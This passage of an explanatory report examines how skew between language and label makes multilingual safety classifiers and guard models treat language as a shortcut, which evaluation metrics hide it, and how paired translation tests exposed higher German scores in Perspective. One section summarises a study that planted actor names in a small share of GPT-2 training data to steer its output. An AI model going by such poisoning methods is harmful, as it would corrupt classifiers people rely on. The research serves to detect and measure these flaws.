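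Another problem was that the skewed review model had a much higher base value for five stars than the balanced one, which left less for the tokens to add and so lowered its SHAP values in every language. Jung and van der Plas therefore trained more models with an extra loss term that rewards equal probabilities for all labels when the whole text is masked. This brought the base values much closer together without reducing accuracy. They used the extra term for all the XLM-R models but not for the main mBERT results, so XLM-R's smaller losses don't necessarily make it the more robust encoder.

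### Stronger skew and larger models

The study used two encoders from 2018 and 2019, two tasks, and one artificial skew for each. Jung and van der Plas point out that real datasets often have uneven totals as well as uneven combinations. Real skew can also be much stronger. For *POLAR*, Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2025) collected about 110,000 online texts in 22 languages and had annotators mark those that express hostility or division between groups. The share of these "polarized" texts is 11% in Hausa, 37% in English, 85% in Hindi and 91% in Khmer. The odds that a text is polarized are about 82 times as high in Khmer as in Hausa, almost the same as the factor of 81 in the Hindi and English example.

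Part of this comes from how the team gathered the texts. They searched with separate keyword lists for each language, and for some languages they used language models to select texts more likely to be polarized.

A 2026 competition used this dataset, and many entrants trained larger models on it. Macko, Debnath and Simko (2026), in *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on all 22 languages together. They expected this to make the model focus on the task rather than the language. But with labels this skewed, pooling the languages also rewards the model for using the language to predict the label.

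The organisers fine-tuned a smaller encoder on each language's data as a baseline. The larger model beat this baseline in 15 languages and fell furthest behind it in Farsi, Amharic, Hausa and Khmer, four of the five languages with the most lopsided labels. Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 9* that the two best systems covering all languages also did poorly in Farsi, Hausa and Khmer, but they did poorly in Italian too, where the labels are fairly even. The organisers suspect that the models lack enough knowledge of local contexts.

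These results can't show whether the larger models rely on language. The test data have much the same skew as the training data, so a model could do badly in Khmer because it flags nearly everything or because it flags too little. Guo and Chang (2026), in *YEZE at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, noticed the "strong cross-lingual prior shift" in the data. But neither they nor Macko and colleagues trained a second model on a balanced version, a comparison needed to separate the effect of the skew from the difficulty of the language.

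Making models larger is unlikely to solve the problem on its own. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that, at least on images, 15 large vision-language models still often relied on misleading cues. Some dataset builders already take precautions. In *M4FC* (2025), Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych released a fact-checking dataset in ten languages, but they recommend only part of the English data for training models to judge claims. They advise using the multilingual versions only for evaluation because of linguistic biases.

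### How rare can a cue be?

In the experiments with reviews and sentence pairs, every text carried the cue. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested how rare a cue can be and still affect a model in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They used GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019, and their cue was an actor's name in an English film review rather than a language.

They cut about 25,000 reviews down to two sentences each. In a few of them, they replaced the actor's name, always using one name in positive reviews and another in negative ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 reviews, each with its original name and with both planted names. These are the accuracies when planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, or about 75 texts, averaged over four pairs of names:

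| Test reviews | Original name | Name from positive reviews | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

Accuracy fell by 33 points on average when the name contradicted the review, but rose when the name agreed with it. Averaged over all four combinations, accuracy was 68% with a planted name and 77% with the original. This 9-point difference hides most of the change, as the average did on XNLI.

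With planted names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified almost every review in which the name contradicted the label. At 0.1%, or about 25 reviews, the effect depended on the name. Planting "Morgan Freeman" in negative test reviews lowered accuracy on them from 70% to 54%, while "Meryl Streep" and "Tom Hanks" made almost no difference. Even a name that matched the label only 80% of the time, also at 0.1%, lowered accuracy on contradictory reviews by 4 points.

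Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how the name affects the output by swapping parts of the model's internal activity between runs with a planted name and runs with a random one. A few attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, caused much of the effect. These heads are in the last layers and push the output towards the name's label regardless of the rest of the review. Switching them off reduced the average loss on contradictory reviews from about 30 points to 6 and barely changed accuracy on reviews with their original names.

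A language might become a cue with even fewer examples than a name, because it marks nearly every token. But GPT-2 may process names quite differently from how a multilingual encoder processes languages, so the experiment can't show that 75 harmless Amharic prompts among 25,000 would teach a guard model to treat Amharic as safe. It is still a good reason to check the language-label cells even for languages with only a few dozen examples.

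## Which test scores reveal the problem and which hide it?

Developers usually shuffle their examples, train a classifier on most of them, and measure accuracy or AUC on the rest. A random split keeps proportions roughly the same, so the test set has the same language-label skew as the training set. If the company in the running example holds back 2,000 of its 10,000 prompts, the test set will contain about 900 harmful and 100 harmless Hindi prompts, and about 100 harmful and 900 harmless English ones. A classifier that labels every Hindi prompt harmful and every English prompt harmless will be right about 90% of the time, as it was in training.

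More careful versions of this procedure don't help. Cross-validation repeats the split several times and averages the results, but every repetition has the same skew. Stratified splitting copies the skew exactly, because it gives the test set the same share of each language-label combination as the full dataset. Both methods can expose a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a language shortcut, because the shortcut works just as well on new examples from the same source.

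### Four comparisons behind one AUC

With two languages, a harmful prompt and a harmless one can be paired in four language combinations. The pooled AUC is the average, across these combinations, of the chance that the harmful prompt scores higher, weighted by how often each combination occurs. In the running example, 90% of the harmful prompts are in Hindi and 90% of the harmless ones are in English. Pairs with a harmful Hindi prompt and a harmless English one therefore make up 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all pairs, while pairs with a harmful English prompt and a harmless Hindi one make up 1%.

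The probabilities come from the optimal classifier's scores with the weak content signal. These scores are log-odds with a variance of 1 in each cell and means of 2.697 for harmful Hindi, 1.697 for harmless Hindi, −1.697 for harmful English and −2.697 for harmless English. The difference between two independent scores has a variance of 2, so a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one with probability Φ(d/√2), where d is the harmful prompt's mean minus the harmless prompt's mean. Within either language, d is 1 and the probability is Φ(0.707) = 0.760. For a harmful English prompt and a harmless Hindi one, d is −3.394 and the probability is Φ(−2.400) = 0.008.

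| Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Chance of correct order | Weight, skewed | Product, skewed | Weight, balanced | Product, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Hindi | 0.760 | 0.09 | 0.0684 | 0.25 | 0.1901 |
| English | English | 0.760 | 0.09 | 0.0684 | 0.25 | 0.1901 |
| Hindi | English | 0.9999 | 0.81 | 0.8099 | 0.25 | 0.2500 |
| English | Hindi | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.0020 |
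| Pooled AUC | | | 1 | 0.947 | 1 | 0.632 |

The classifier scores harmful English prompts above harmless Hindi ones only 0.8% of the time, but on skewed data this failure affects just 1% of the pairs. Most of the 0.947 score comes from pairs that language alone would rank correctly.

A classifier that ignores the language has an AUC of 0.760 for every pairing, so its AUC is also 0.760 on both test sets. It scores far below the classifier that uses the language on the skewed test, but well above it on the balanced test. Within each language, both classifiers have an AUC of 0.760, so this measure doesn't show the difference between them.

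### Checks that need no model

The quickest check is to count the texts in each language-label cell. This takes minutes and reveals strong skew and nearly empty cells, but it can miss skew within a cell. If all the harmless Hindi prompts are news headlines and all the harmful ones come from chat logs, a model can learn to recognise headlines even if the counts are equal.

Developers can use these counts to build a language-only baseline and compare their model with it. The baseline ignores each text's content and scores it by the share of positives that its language had in the training data. On the skewed test set in the running example, the baseline has an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.90. (It orders 81% of the pairs of a positive and a negative text correctly and 1% wrongly, and the other 18% are ties, which count half.) The trained classifier's accuracy of 90.1% and AUC of 0.947 are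 much less impressive next to these figures. On a balanced test set, the baseline's accuracy drops to 50% and its AUC to 0.5.

This baseline can score well on real datasets. In the *POLAR* data on polarized texts, it would be right for about nine in ten Hausa and Khmer texts.

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) ran the same kind of check with length instead of language. A classifier that saw only the number of tokens in a prompt had an AUC of 0.688 on one of their test sets and 0.534 on the other. They learned from this that length partly predicted the correct label in the first set.

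A language-only baseline measures how well language alone predicts the labels in a dataset, not whether a model relies on it. A model can score far above the baseline and still use language to decide borderline cases. A model may also rely on language when the baseline is near 0.5. Language may predict the label only for some topics, or a guard model may have learned the shortcut from earlier training data that its new developers never saw.

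### Error rates in each language

A trained model's most useful scores are its false positive and false negative rates in each language, measured at the threshold that will be used in practice. Each rate covers texts with a single label in a single language, so the skew of the test set doesn't distort it. In the running example, the false positive rates of 95.5% in Hindi and 0.35% in English would show up even on the skewed test set, where the pooled accuracy looks fine.

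Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, give an example of how much these rates can add to AUC. Their detector compares each prompt with 13,811 English attack prompts and flags it if it is similar enough to any of them. They translated a set of harmful and harmless English prompts into three languages with Google Translate and with M2M100, an open translation model:

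| Test prompts | AUC | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.829 | 98.1% | 80.1% |
| Russian (Google) | 0.806 | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Chinese (Google) | 0.792 | 88.6% | 52.4% |
| Arabic (Google) | 0.782 | 83.5% | 45.8% |
| Arabic (M2M100) | 0.765 | 69.9% | 29.0% |

The AUCs are within 0.07 of each other, but the false positive rates differ by up to 51 points. If the scores in each class are roughly normal, the M2M100 Arabic prompts score about one and a half standard deviations lower than the English ones, whether harmful or harmless, which is close to a pure language offset. Language-label skew can't be the cause, because nobody trained this detector on labeled examples in several languages. English prompts probably score higher because the reference prompts are also in English.

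Rates from a small sample can be badly off. Suppose a guard flags none of 300 harmless Hindi texts. If its true false positive rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when f is 0.99%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, so a service with a million harmless Hindi messages a day might wrongly flag 10,000 of them. If none are flagged, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless texts per language.

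Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, reports per-language error rates with such bounds. A software company commissioned the study, which tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. For three of the six harms, the service flagged none of the roughly 117 harmless English messages, which still allows a rate of up to 3.2%. (Tuzhykov uses a two-sided interval, which gives a somewhat higher bound than the rule of thumb.) Pooled over all harms, these are the results for English and for messages originally written in Ukrainian:

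| Language | AUC | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | 95% interval for harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 88.6% | 1.3% | 0.7% to 2.4% |
| Ukrainian | 0.975 | 92.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% to 8.7% |

The service flags more of both classes in Ukrainian and ranks them equally well, as it would if its Ukrainian scores were shifted slightly upward. In a direct comparison of the counts for harmless messages, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. This is a better test of the difference than checking whether the intervals overlap, which they do slightly.

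Even so, an offset may not be the explanation. All seven of the Ukrainian false positives were harmful messages that the generating model had edited just enough to make them harmless. The service flagged 7 of 36 such messages in Ukrainian, 3 of 111 in English, and none of 12 that were translations from English. The ones written in Ukrainian may have been harder to classify. Per-language rates can't rule this out, because they come from different texts. A paired translation test avoids this problem by scoring the same content in two languages.

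### AUC within and across languages

Error rates depend on the threshold, which may change after launch. To look for bias at all thresholds, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, split AUC by group. They were studying toxicity classifiers that scored comments too high for mentioning, say, gay or Muslim people. Each of their three AUCs uses a different part of the data. "Background" means everything outside the group:

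| Metric | Positive examples from | Negative examples from | Running example, with Hindi as the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | 0.760 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the background | the group | 0.008 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | the background | 0.9999 |

A low BPSN AUC signals likely false positives in the group, and a low BNSP AUC signals likely false negatives. Borkan and colleagues tested an early version of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, on simple template sentences. For sentences with the word "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 but the BPSN AUC was 0.43. Among sentences with the word, the model separated toxic from harmless ones almost perfectly, but more often than not it scored a harmless sentence with the word above a toxic one without it. A later version, trained on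 extra data to reduce this bias, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

AUC within a language can't detect a constant offset in that language's scores, because the offset doesn't change their order. It is useful, though, for detecting weak understanding of the language. Studies that report only the AUC within each language, as many do, will miss the language confound.

AUC across languages can also miss an offset if the classes are so far apart that the offset doesn't lift negatives in one language above positives in the other. In one of the simulations by Borkan and colleagues, all three AUCs were at least 0.99 although the group's scores were clearly too high. They therefore added the average equality gap, which compares positives with positives. This gap is the chance that a positive from the group outscores one from the background, minus one half, so it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and should be 0. It was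 0.42 in the simulation and would be 0.499 in the running example. A second version compares negatives with negatives. Such a gap may not matter in practice if the threshold separates the classes well in both languages.

When the background contains many languages, their own offsets can partly hide the group's. Comparing every language with every other avoids this. For 20 languages, the result is a grid of 400 AUCs. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) already had the idea, in *Model and Evaluation*, that evaluations should compare languages with each other as well as groups of people within each language.

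### A balanced test set

If a test set has equal numbers of prompts in every cell (each combination of language and label), a classifier can't raise its score by detecting the language, so pooled scores are meaningful again. Averaging the accuracies of the four cells in a skewed test set approximates this. In the running example, the average is 52.1%, the same as the accuracy on balanced data. But the average is unreliable when some cells are small. The skewed test set has only about 100 harmless Hindi prompts, and if a model flagged 10 of them, the true rate at which it flags such prompts could be about 5% to 17%. Collecting more harmless Hindi prompts is better than giving a few of them a large weight.

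A balanced test can understate the problem if developers look only at overall accuracy. In Jung and van der Plas's experiments, accuracy on balanced data fell by less than three points while the predictions leaned clearly towards each language's common label. Precision, the share of flags that are right, also doesn't carry over from balanced data to real use. The service that Tuzhykov tested had a precision of 95.7% on balanced English data for social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). If only 1% of real messages were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 18% of its flags would be right.

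The easiest way to fill the cells is to translate existing texts, but then all versions of a text must go into the same split. A multilingual encoder gives translations similar representations, so if the English version of a prompt is in the training data and the Hindi version is in the test data, the model may classify the Hindi one correctly because it was trained on the English one. This can hide a language confound, since the model may pass a harmless Hindi prompt that it would have flagged without the English version in training. Such leaks are almost certain if each text is assigned to a split separately. With ten languages and a fifth of all texts held out at random, the chance that none of a test prompt's nine translations is in the training data is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million.

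*HaloGuard 1.0* uses a fixed rule to assign each family of texts to just one of training, evaluation or testing. A family contains an original prompt, its harmless counterpart on the same topic, all rewordings and encodings of either one, and all translations.

Translations also make a test set look larger than it is. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the report on a guard that checks a language model's answers, describes a test on 29,053 responses from 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. A guard that misjudges a conversation in German is more likely to misjudge it in Dutch too, so error bars that treat all 29,053 responses as independent would be too narrow.

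### Easy and hard harmless examples

All of these scores also depend on which harmless texts are in the test set. In September 2026, Balani and Panda published a study of how much this choice matters across languages, using probes trained to recognise harmful prompts from a language model's internal activity. Earlier that year, Aziz and colleagues had found that such probes transfer from English to low-resource languages with almost no loss, and concluded that models represent harm well in those languages.

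Balani and Panda trained each probe, a logistic regression on the activity at the last token of the prompt, on English alone. They then tested it on machine translations into nine languages. In the easy condition, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training chatbots. In the hard condition, both came from XSTest, which contrasts 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous with 200 unsafe ones in similar wording. Each condition had 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. These are the AUCs for six of the ten languages, on the models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B:

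| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

Qwen's probe seems to work in every language when tested on easy examples, but on hard ones it is barely better than chance in Amharic (95% interval 0.496 to 0.601). On average, the AUC dropped from easy to hard examples by 0.003 in English, 0.017 in the three high-resource languages, 0.042 in the three mid-resource ones and 0.276 in the three low-resource ones.

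Bad translations could produce the same pattern, so Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese matched about equally well, but their AUCs dropped by 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019 respectively. Translation quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though a translation can lose the double meaning that makes an XSTest prompt hard and still match well letter by letter. Part of the drop may also come from how finely each model's tokenizer splits a language. When they controlled for this as well, the effect of a language's resource level was no longer statistically significant, which isn't surprising with only nine languages.

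The two conditions differ in their harmful prompts as well as their harmless ones, so the harmless prompts may not account for the entire drop. The probe was trained only on English, so it can't have learned to use language as a shortcut, and the study is instead about weak understanding of a language. Each AUC is computed within one language, so it would miss a uniform shift in that language's scores anyway.

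The results are a good reason to test a multilingual guard on hard harmless examples in every language, especially low-resource ones. Easy harmless examples are just as necessary, because flagging a Chinese remark about nice weather is a far clearer sign of a language confound than flagging a question about how to kill a process. *HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes these two kinds of false positive and notes that they require different training data.

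### What guard-model evaluations report

Recent evaluations of guard models cover many languages, but few report how much harmless text the guard flags in each. Some measure only how much unsafe text it catches. The main metric in *SEALGuard* (2025), which covers English and nine Southeast Asian languages, is the share of unsafe prompts that a guard catches, so a guard that flagged every Thai prompt would get a perfect score in Thai.

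The more common choice is F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. With TP for harmful texts that the guard flags, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

False positives lower F1, but how much depends on the proportion of harmful to harmless prompts in the test set. On the skewed data of the running example, the classifier has an F1 of 0.95 in Hindi and 0.08 in English. A developer would conclude that it works very well in Hindi and needs more work in English, although it flags 95.5% of harmless Hindi prompts. On balanced Hindi data, its F1 would be 0.675, barely above the 0.667 of a classifier that flagged every prompt.

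Guards that behave very differently can also have similar F1 scores. *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark based on the AI regulations of different regions, reports an F1 of 0.48 for Llama-Guard-3-1B and 0.50 for Llama-Guard-3-8B on its simplest queries. The smaller guard flags 46% of both the harmful and the harmless queries, so it does no better than chance at telling them apart. The larger one flags 34% of the harmful queries and 3% of the harmless ones. *BabelSafe* gives these rates for all languages together, but only F1 for each language.

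Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, similarly give F1 by language, but false positive rates only for harmless images and documents. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) has a table of guards in ten languages that reports only F1. *Exstill* (2026) compares how many harmless prompts several guards flag (9.8% for its own, 17.8% to 29.2% for three others), but summarises results in languages other than English as an average F1. Accuracy would be no better. *SingGuard* (2026) points out that several guards rarely flag text in languages other than English, which inflates their accuracy while their recall collapses.

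A few evaluations, including Tuzhykov's, do give error rates by language. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested guards that approve or block an AI agent's actions, translating only the user's request. One guard with 30 billion parameters had a higher rate of blocking safe actions than it did in English, by 4.7 percentage points in German and 5.0 in Amharic, but only 0.1 in French. A smaller guard's rate of missed attacks was 7.4 points higher in Amharic than in English. An evaluation only in English would not show either problem.

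*HaloGuard 1.0* has the most striking figures. These are for its smaller model, whose overall F1 across languages is 86.1:

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 87.1 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 86.4 |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 85.9 |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 89.8 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 66.6 |
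| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 66.2 |

Judging from the rows, about 43% of the test prompts were harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of about 60. In its worst group, the guard scores only six points higher. The overall false positive rate, 23.9%, matches an average over the 17 languages of the PolyGuardPrompts benchmark. Those include only one Indic language (Hindi) and one Southeast Asian language (Thai), so the two worst rows probably describe Hindi and Thai alone.

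*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the errors partly to what remains of the old link between non-Latin script and harm, and partly to the small share of harmful examples in these languages' training data. Neither explanation fits the figures well. Chinese, Japanese and Korean don't use Latin script either, yet the guard flags about as many harmless prompts in them as in English. They also have a smaller share of harmful training examples (25.4%) than the Indic languages (28.7%), and a small share should lower a language's scores rather than raise them.

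The error rates suggest that the guard has trouble separating harmful from harmless prompts in Hindi, and that its threshold is low for every language. An offset for Hindi seems less likely. If the scores are roughly normal with the same spread in both classes, the average harmful and harmless prompts are 3.5 standard deviations apart in English but only 1.1 apart for Indic prompts, and the midpoint between the two averages is about one standard deviation above the threshold in both cases. The AUC within Hindi would help to settle this, because it should be close to the English AUC if the problem is an offset, but only about 0.78 if the guard separates the classes poorly.

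## Does the score change when only the language changes?

A paired translation test holds the content fixed, unlike a comparison of error rates on separate sets of texts. A tester translates each text, scores both versions and subtracts one score from the other. With a few thousand texts, the tester can see how the differences are distributed and, for any threshold, how often the two versions get different decisions.

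The test needs no labels, because a text and a faithful translation should get the same score whatever the right answer is. The only access it requires is permission to submit texts to the model, so outsiders can run it on a commercial service.

### How to read the differences

In the running example, the optimal classifier would score the Hindi version of every prompt 4.394 higher in log-odds than the English version, and it would make different decisions on the two versions in about 95% of the pairs.

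A constant offset between languages is easier to see in log-odds than in scores between 0 and 1, where it looks uneven. Multiplying the odds by nine moves a score of 0.01 to 0.08, one of 0.50 to 0.90 and one of 0.95 to 0.99, but in log-odds all three differences are 2.197. If the model is poor at interpreting one of the languages, the differences instead vary from text to text, or harmful texts score lower in that language and harmless ones score higher.

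The direction of the flips matters too. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, a guard flags 60 only in Hindi and 10 only in English. If the guard were equally likely to flag either language, the 70 flips would split 35 each way, give or take 4. A split of 60 to 10 is far outside that range. An even split would mean that translation changes some of the classifier's answers without making either answer more likely overall.

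### German on Perspective

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of this kind on Perspective, the toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective's users typically treat a text as toxic if it scores above a threshold of 0.5 to 0.7.

The audit used three datasets. The first contains 2.7 million random tweets from eleven European countries, dated 2018 to 2021, with 27.5% from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The second contains tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, 1.2 million in German and 1.5 million in Italian. The third contains summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia articles that exist in both German and English. The researchers scored the first dataset in September 2022 and the other two between September and December 2023.

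| Texts | Median score, German | Median score, comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random tweets, by country | 0.075 | 0.023 (eight other countries) |
| Vaccine tweets | 0.132 | 0.026 (Italian tweets) |
| Vaccine tweets and their translations | 0.132 | 0.012 (English translations) |

The first two rows compare different texts, so the gap could exist because German speakers are ruder on Twitter. Only the last row compares each tweet with its translation. Nogara and colleagues translated the tweets into English with Argos Translate, an open-source program. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, the median difference in score between a German tweet and its translation was 0.085. (This needn't equal 0.132 minus 0.012, because the tweet with the median score in German is usually not the one with the median score in English.) For Italian tweets, the median difference was within about 0.01 of zero.

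In *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool*, an article from the institute of one of the researchers, Lee reports that the German versions scored "8.5% higher". That understates the result, because the difference is 8.5% of the whole scale and the German median is eleven times the English one.

### What "four times more" removals means

Neither median is near 0.5, so most German tweets would stay up. Moderation depends on the few tweets with high scores. Nogara and colleagues therefore counted how many tweets a platform would remove at different thresholds, using the German scores and the translations' scores. The median increase was 429.94%.

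This increase is added to the English number, so for every 100 removals the translations lead to, the German originals lead to about 530, or 5.3 times as many. The study's abstract uses the phrase "four times more" tweets and users, which many readers will take to mean 400. At a threshold of 0.7, the researchers put the figure at ten times.

The larger figure at 0.7 doesn't show that the bias is worse for nastier tweets, because a constant shift has the same effect. Suppose English scores follow a normal distribution in log-odds, and German scores follow the same one moved up by 0.8 standard deviations:

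| Threshold, in standard deviations above the English mean | Removed in English | Removed in German | Ratio | Extra removals per 1,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 42.1% | 2.7 | 262 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 11.5% | 5.1 | 92 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.4% | 10.3 | 13 |

As the threshold rises, the ratio grows but the number of wrongly removed tweets shrinks. To see how many of its users the problem affects, a platform needs the last column rather than the ratio.

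### Did the translation soften the tweets?

If a translation program turns a vulgar insult into a mild one, the English score drops even if Perspective treats both languages alike. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) scored Portuguese posts without translating them because earlier work had found that translation into English lowered scores, most of all for highly toxic comments.

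The Italian tweets partly answer this objection, since the same program translated tweets on the same topic and the scores barely changed. But Argos may be worse at translating German insults than Italian ones, or Perspective may score Italian slightly too low, which would hide some softening by the translation. Nogara and colleagues also ran a reverse check that started from Italian, and they describe their finding as robust across translations.

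Translating in both directions can separate the two effects. Let L be the amount by which Perspective scores German above equivalent English, and t the amount by which translation lowers a score. Subtracting the English score from the German one then gives

L + t for German tweets translated into English, and
L − t for English texts translated into German.

The average of the two results is L if translation softens text equally in both directions and the texts are of a similar kind. If softening were the only cause of the score differences, L would be zero and the German version would score lower whenever it was the translation.

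Two smaller checks translated text from English, and German still scored higher. *From One to Many* (2024) reports that 50 toxic English sentences scored higher on average after Google Translate put them into German and Portuguese. In Portuguese, 34 of the 50 scored higher, and a split at least this uneven would happen 1.5% of the time if language made no difference. *Aya Model* (2024) reports a similar check with harmless English prompts, and Perspective flagged about 5% more of them in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese. Softening in translation can't explain either result, because it would lower the scores. The results also make the untranslated Portuguese scores look less reliable, because part of the drop that earlier researchers blamed on translation may have come from Perspective scoring Portuguese too high.

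A translation program could also make texts harsher, which would produce the same pattern in these two checks. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) looked for added toxicity in 207 languages and flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations from any system it tested, though Argos and the 2024 version of Google Translate may behave differently. The developers first had to correct for language offsets in their own toxicity classifier, so they scored professionally written harmless sentences in every language and used each language's scores as its baseline. This correction works if toxic texts shift by the same amount as harmless ones, which can't be tested with harmless sentences alone.

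Testers can check a translation by translating it back into the original language. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, compared original prompts with versions that had been translated into another language and back. A moderation model gave both versions the same flag in 98.9% of cases, and the average score changed by only 0.0055. Because both versions are in the same language, a language offset can't affect this comparison. The check can still miss an error that the back-translation happens to undo, and this audit used only automated models as judges.

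People wrote the Wikipedia summaries separately in each language, and the summaries contain few insults to soften, yet the German ones still scored higher. They are not exact equivalents, but there is little reason to expect an encyclopedia to be more toxic in German. The median difference for tweets also mostly reflects ordinary tweets, since a typical vaccine tweet isn't abusive. The upward shift for ordinary German text is therefore well supported. The removal figures are less certain because they depend on the most toxic tweets, which translation is likely to soften most.

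*Grounding Toxicity in Real-World Events across Languages* (2024) compared Perspective with human judgements of real comments and also found differences between languages. Perspective wrongly marked about 7% of 240 non-toxic German comments as toxic, but only 1% of 178 Spanish ones and practically none of 252 Dutch ones.

### The cause is unknown

Language-label skew could produce a shift of this size. Perspective's scores aren't plain probabilities, but if they were, the medians of 0.132 and 0.012 would differ by a factor of 12.5 in odds. Training data in which 5% of the English texts and 40% of the German ones were toxic would give about the same factor. Nobody outside Google can count the training examples.

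The German scores also spike at certain values, which skew doesn't explain. Rounded to eight decimal places, the ten most common values made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. In the other countries, scores were spread smoothly. Nogara and colleagues looked for a trigger but didn't find one. Letters such as ä and ü made little difference (the median score was 0.08 with them and 0.07 without), and Swedish tweets, which have similar letters, showed no spikes. Common words such as "nicht" and "die" were somewhat more frequent in the affected tweets, but tweets without those words had the spikes too. Two simple classifiers did no better than chance at predicting from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the repeated scores.

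The step that converts the model's raw output into the published score may be responsible. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. If that conversion works in steps, it gives many different raw outputs exactly the same score. If Jigsaw also fitted it separately for German, on too few or untypical texts, it could raise German scores overall. This is a guess, but it would explain why the words of a tweet don't predict the spikes. Stricter German annotators could also explain the shift, but not the spikes. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were or which guidelines they followed, so outsiders can't explain the disparities they measure.

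The results for Hindi suggest that one service can have different problems in different languages. Perspective flagged more harmless prompts in Hindi than in English in the Aya check, but Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Poor accuracy in Hindi could explain both results. An upward offset can't, although it would fit the German results, where toxic and harmless sentences both scored higher. The Hindi evidence is thin, though, and Jigsaw replaced the model in the years between the two results.

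Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing new versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a large set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The German results therefore describe the service as it was in 2022 and 2023, and may not hold for later versions.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. The announcement doesn't mention the German finding, and Lee's article includes no comment from Google. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to compare languages within that archive, but nobody will be able to score new translations after the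 shutdown. Hartmann's group has asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language and the annotation guidelines, which could help explain the German scores.

### Tests that native speakers write

A translated test contains only what someone wrote in the original language. It won't include an insult based on caste if the source texts are English tweets, and it may phrase things in ways no native speaker would. For *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) therefore had native speakers with experience in hate speech research write the test cases. These experts freely adapted an English test suite and chose target groups to suit each language.

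The suite has 36,582 short cases in ten languages, and about 70% of them are hateful. Each language has 25 to 27 tests, each covering one kind of statement, such as hate with profanity or a harmless remark that names a minority. Because templates generated 88.6% of the cases, many differ only in the group they name, and the suite provides less independent evidence than the same number of individually written cases would.

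Röttger and colleagues tried the suite on a version of XLM-R that they had fine-tuned on hate speech datasets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. These are the shares of cases that the model labelled hateful, in five of the ten languages:

| Language | Neutral statements naming a group | Positive statements about a group | Hate with profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.7% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
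| Hindi | 50.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Portuguese | 43.4% | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| Italian | 16.4% | 18.6% | 80.0% |
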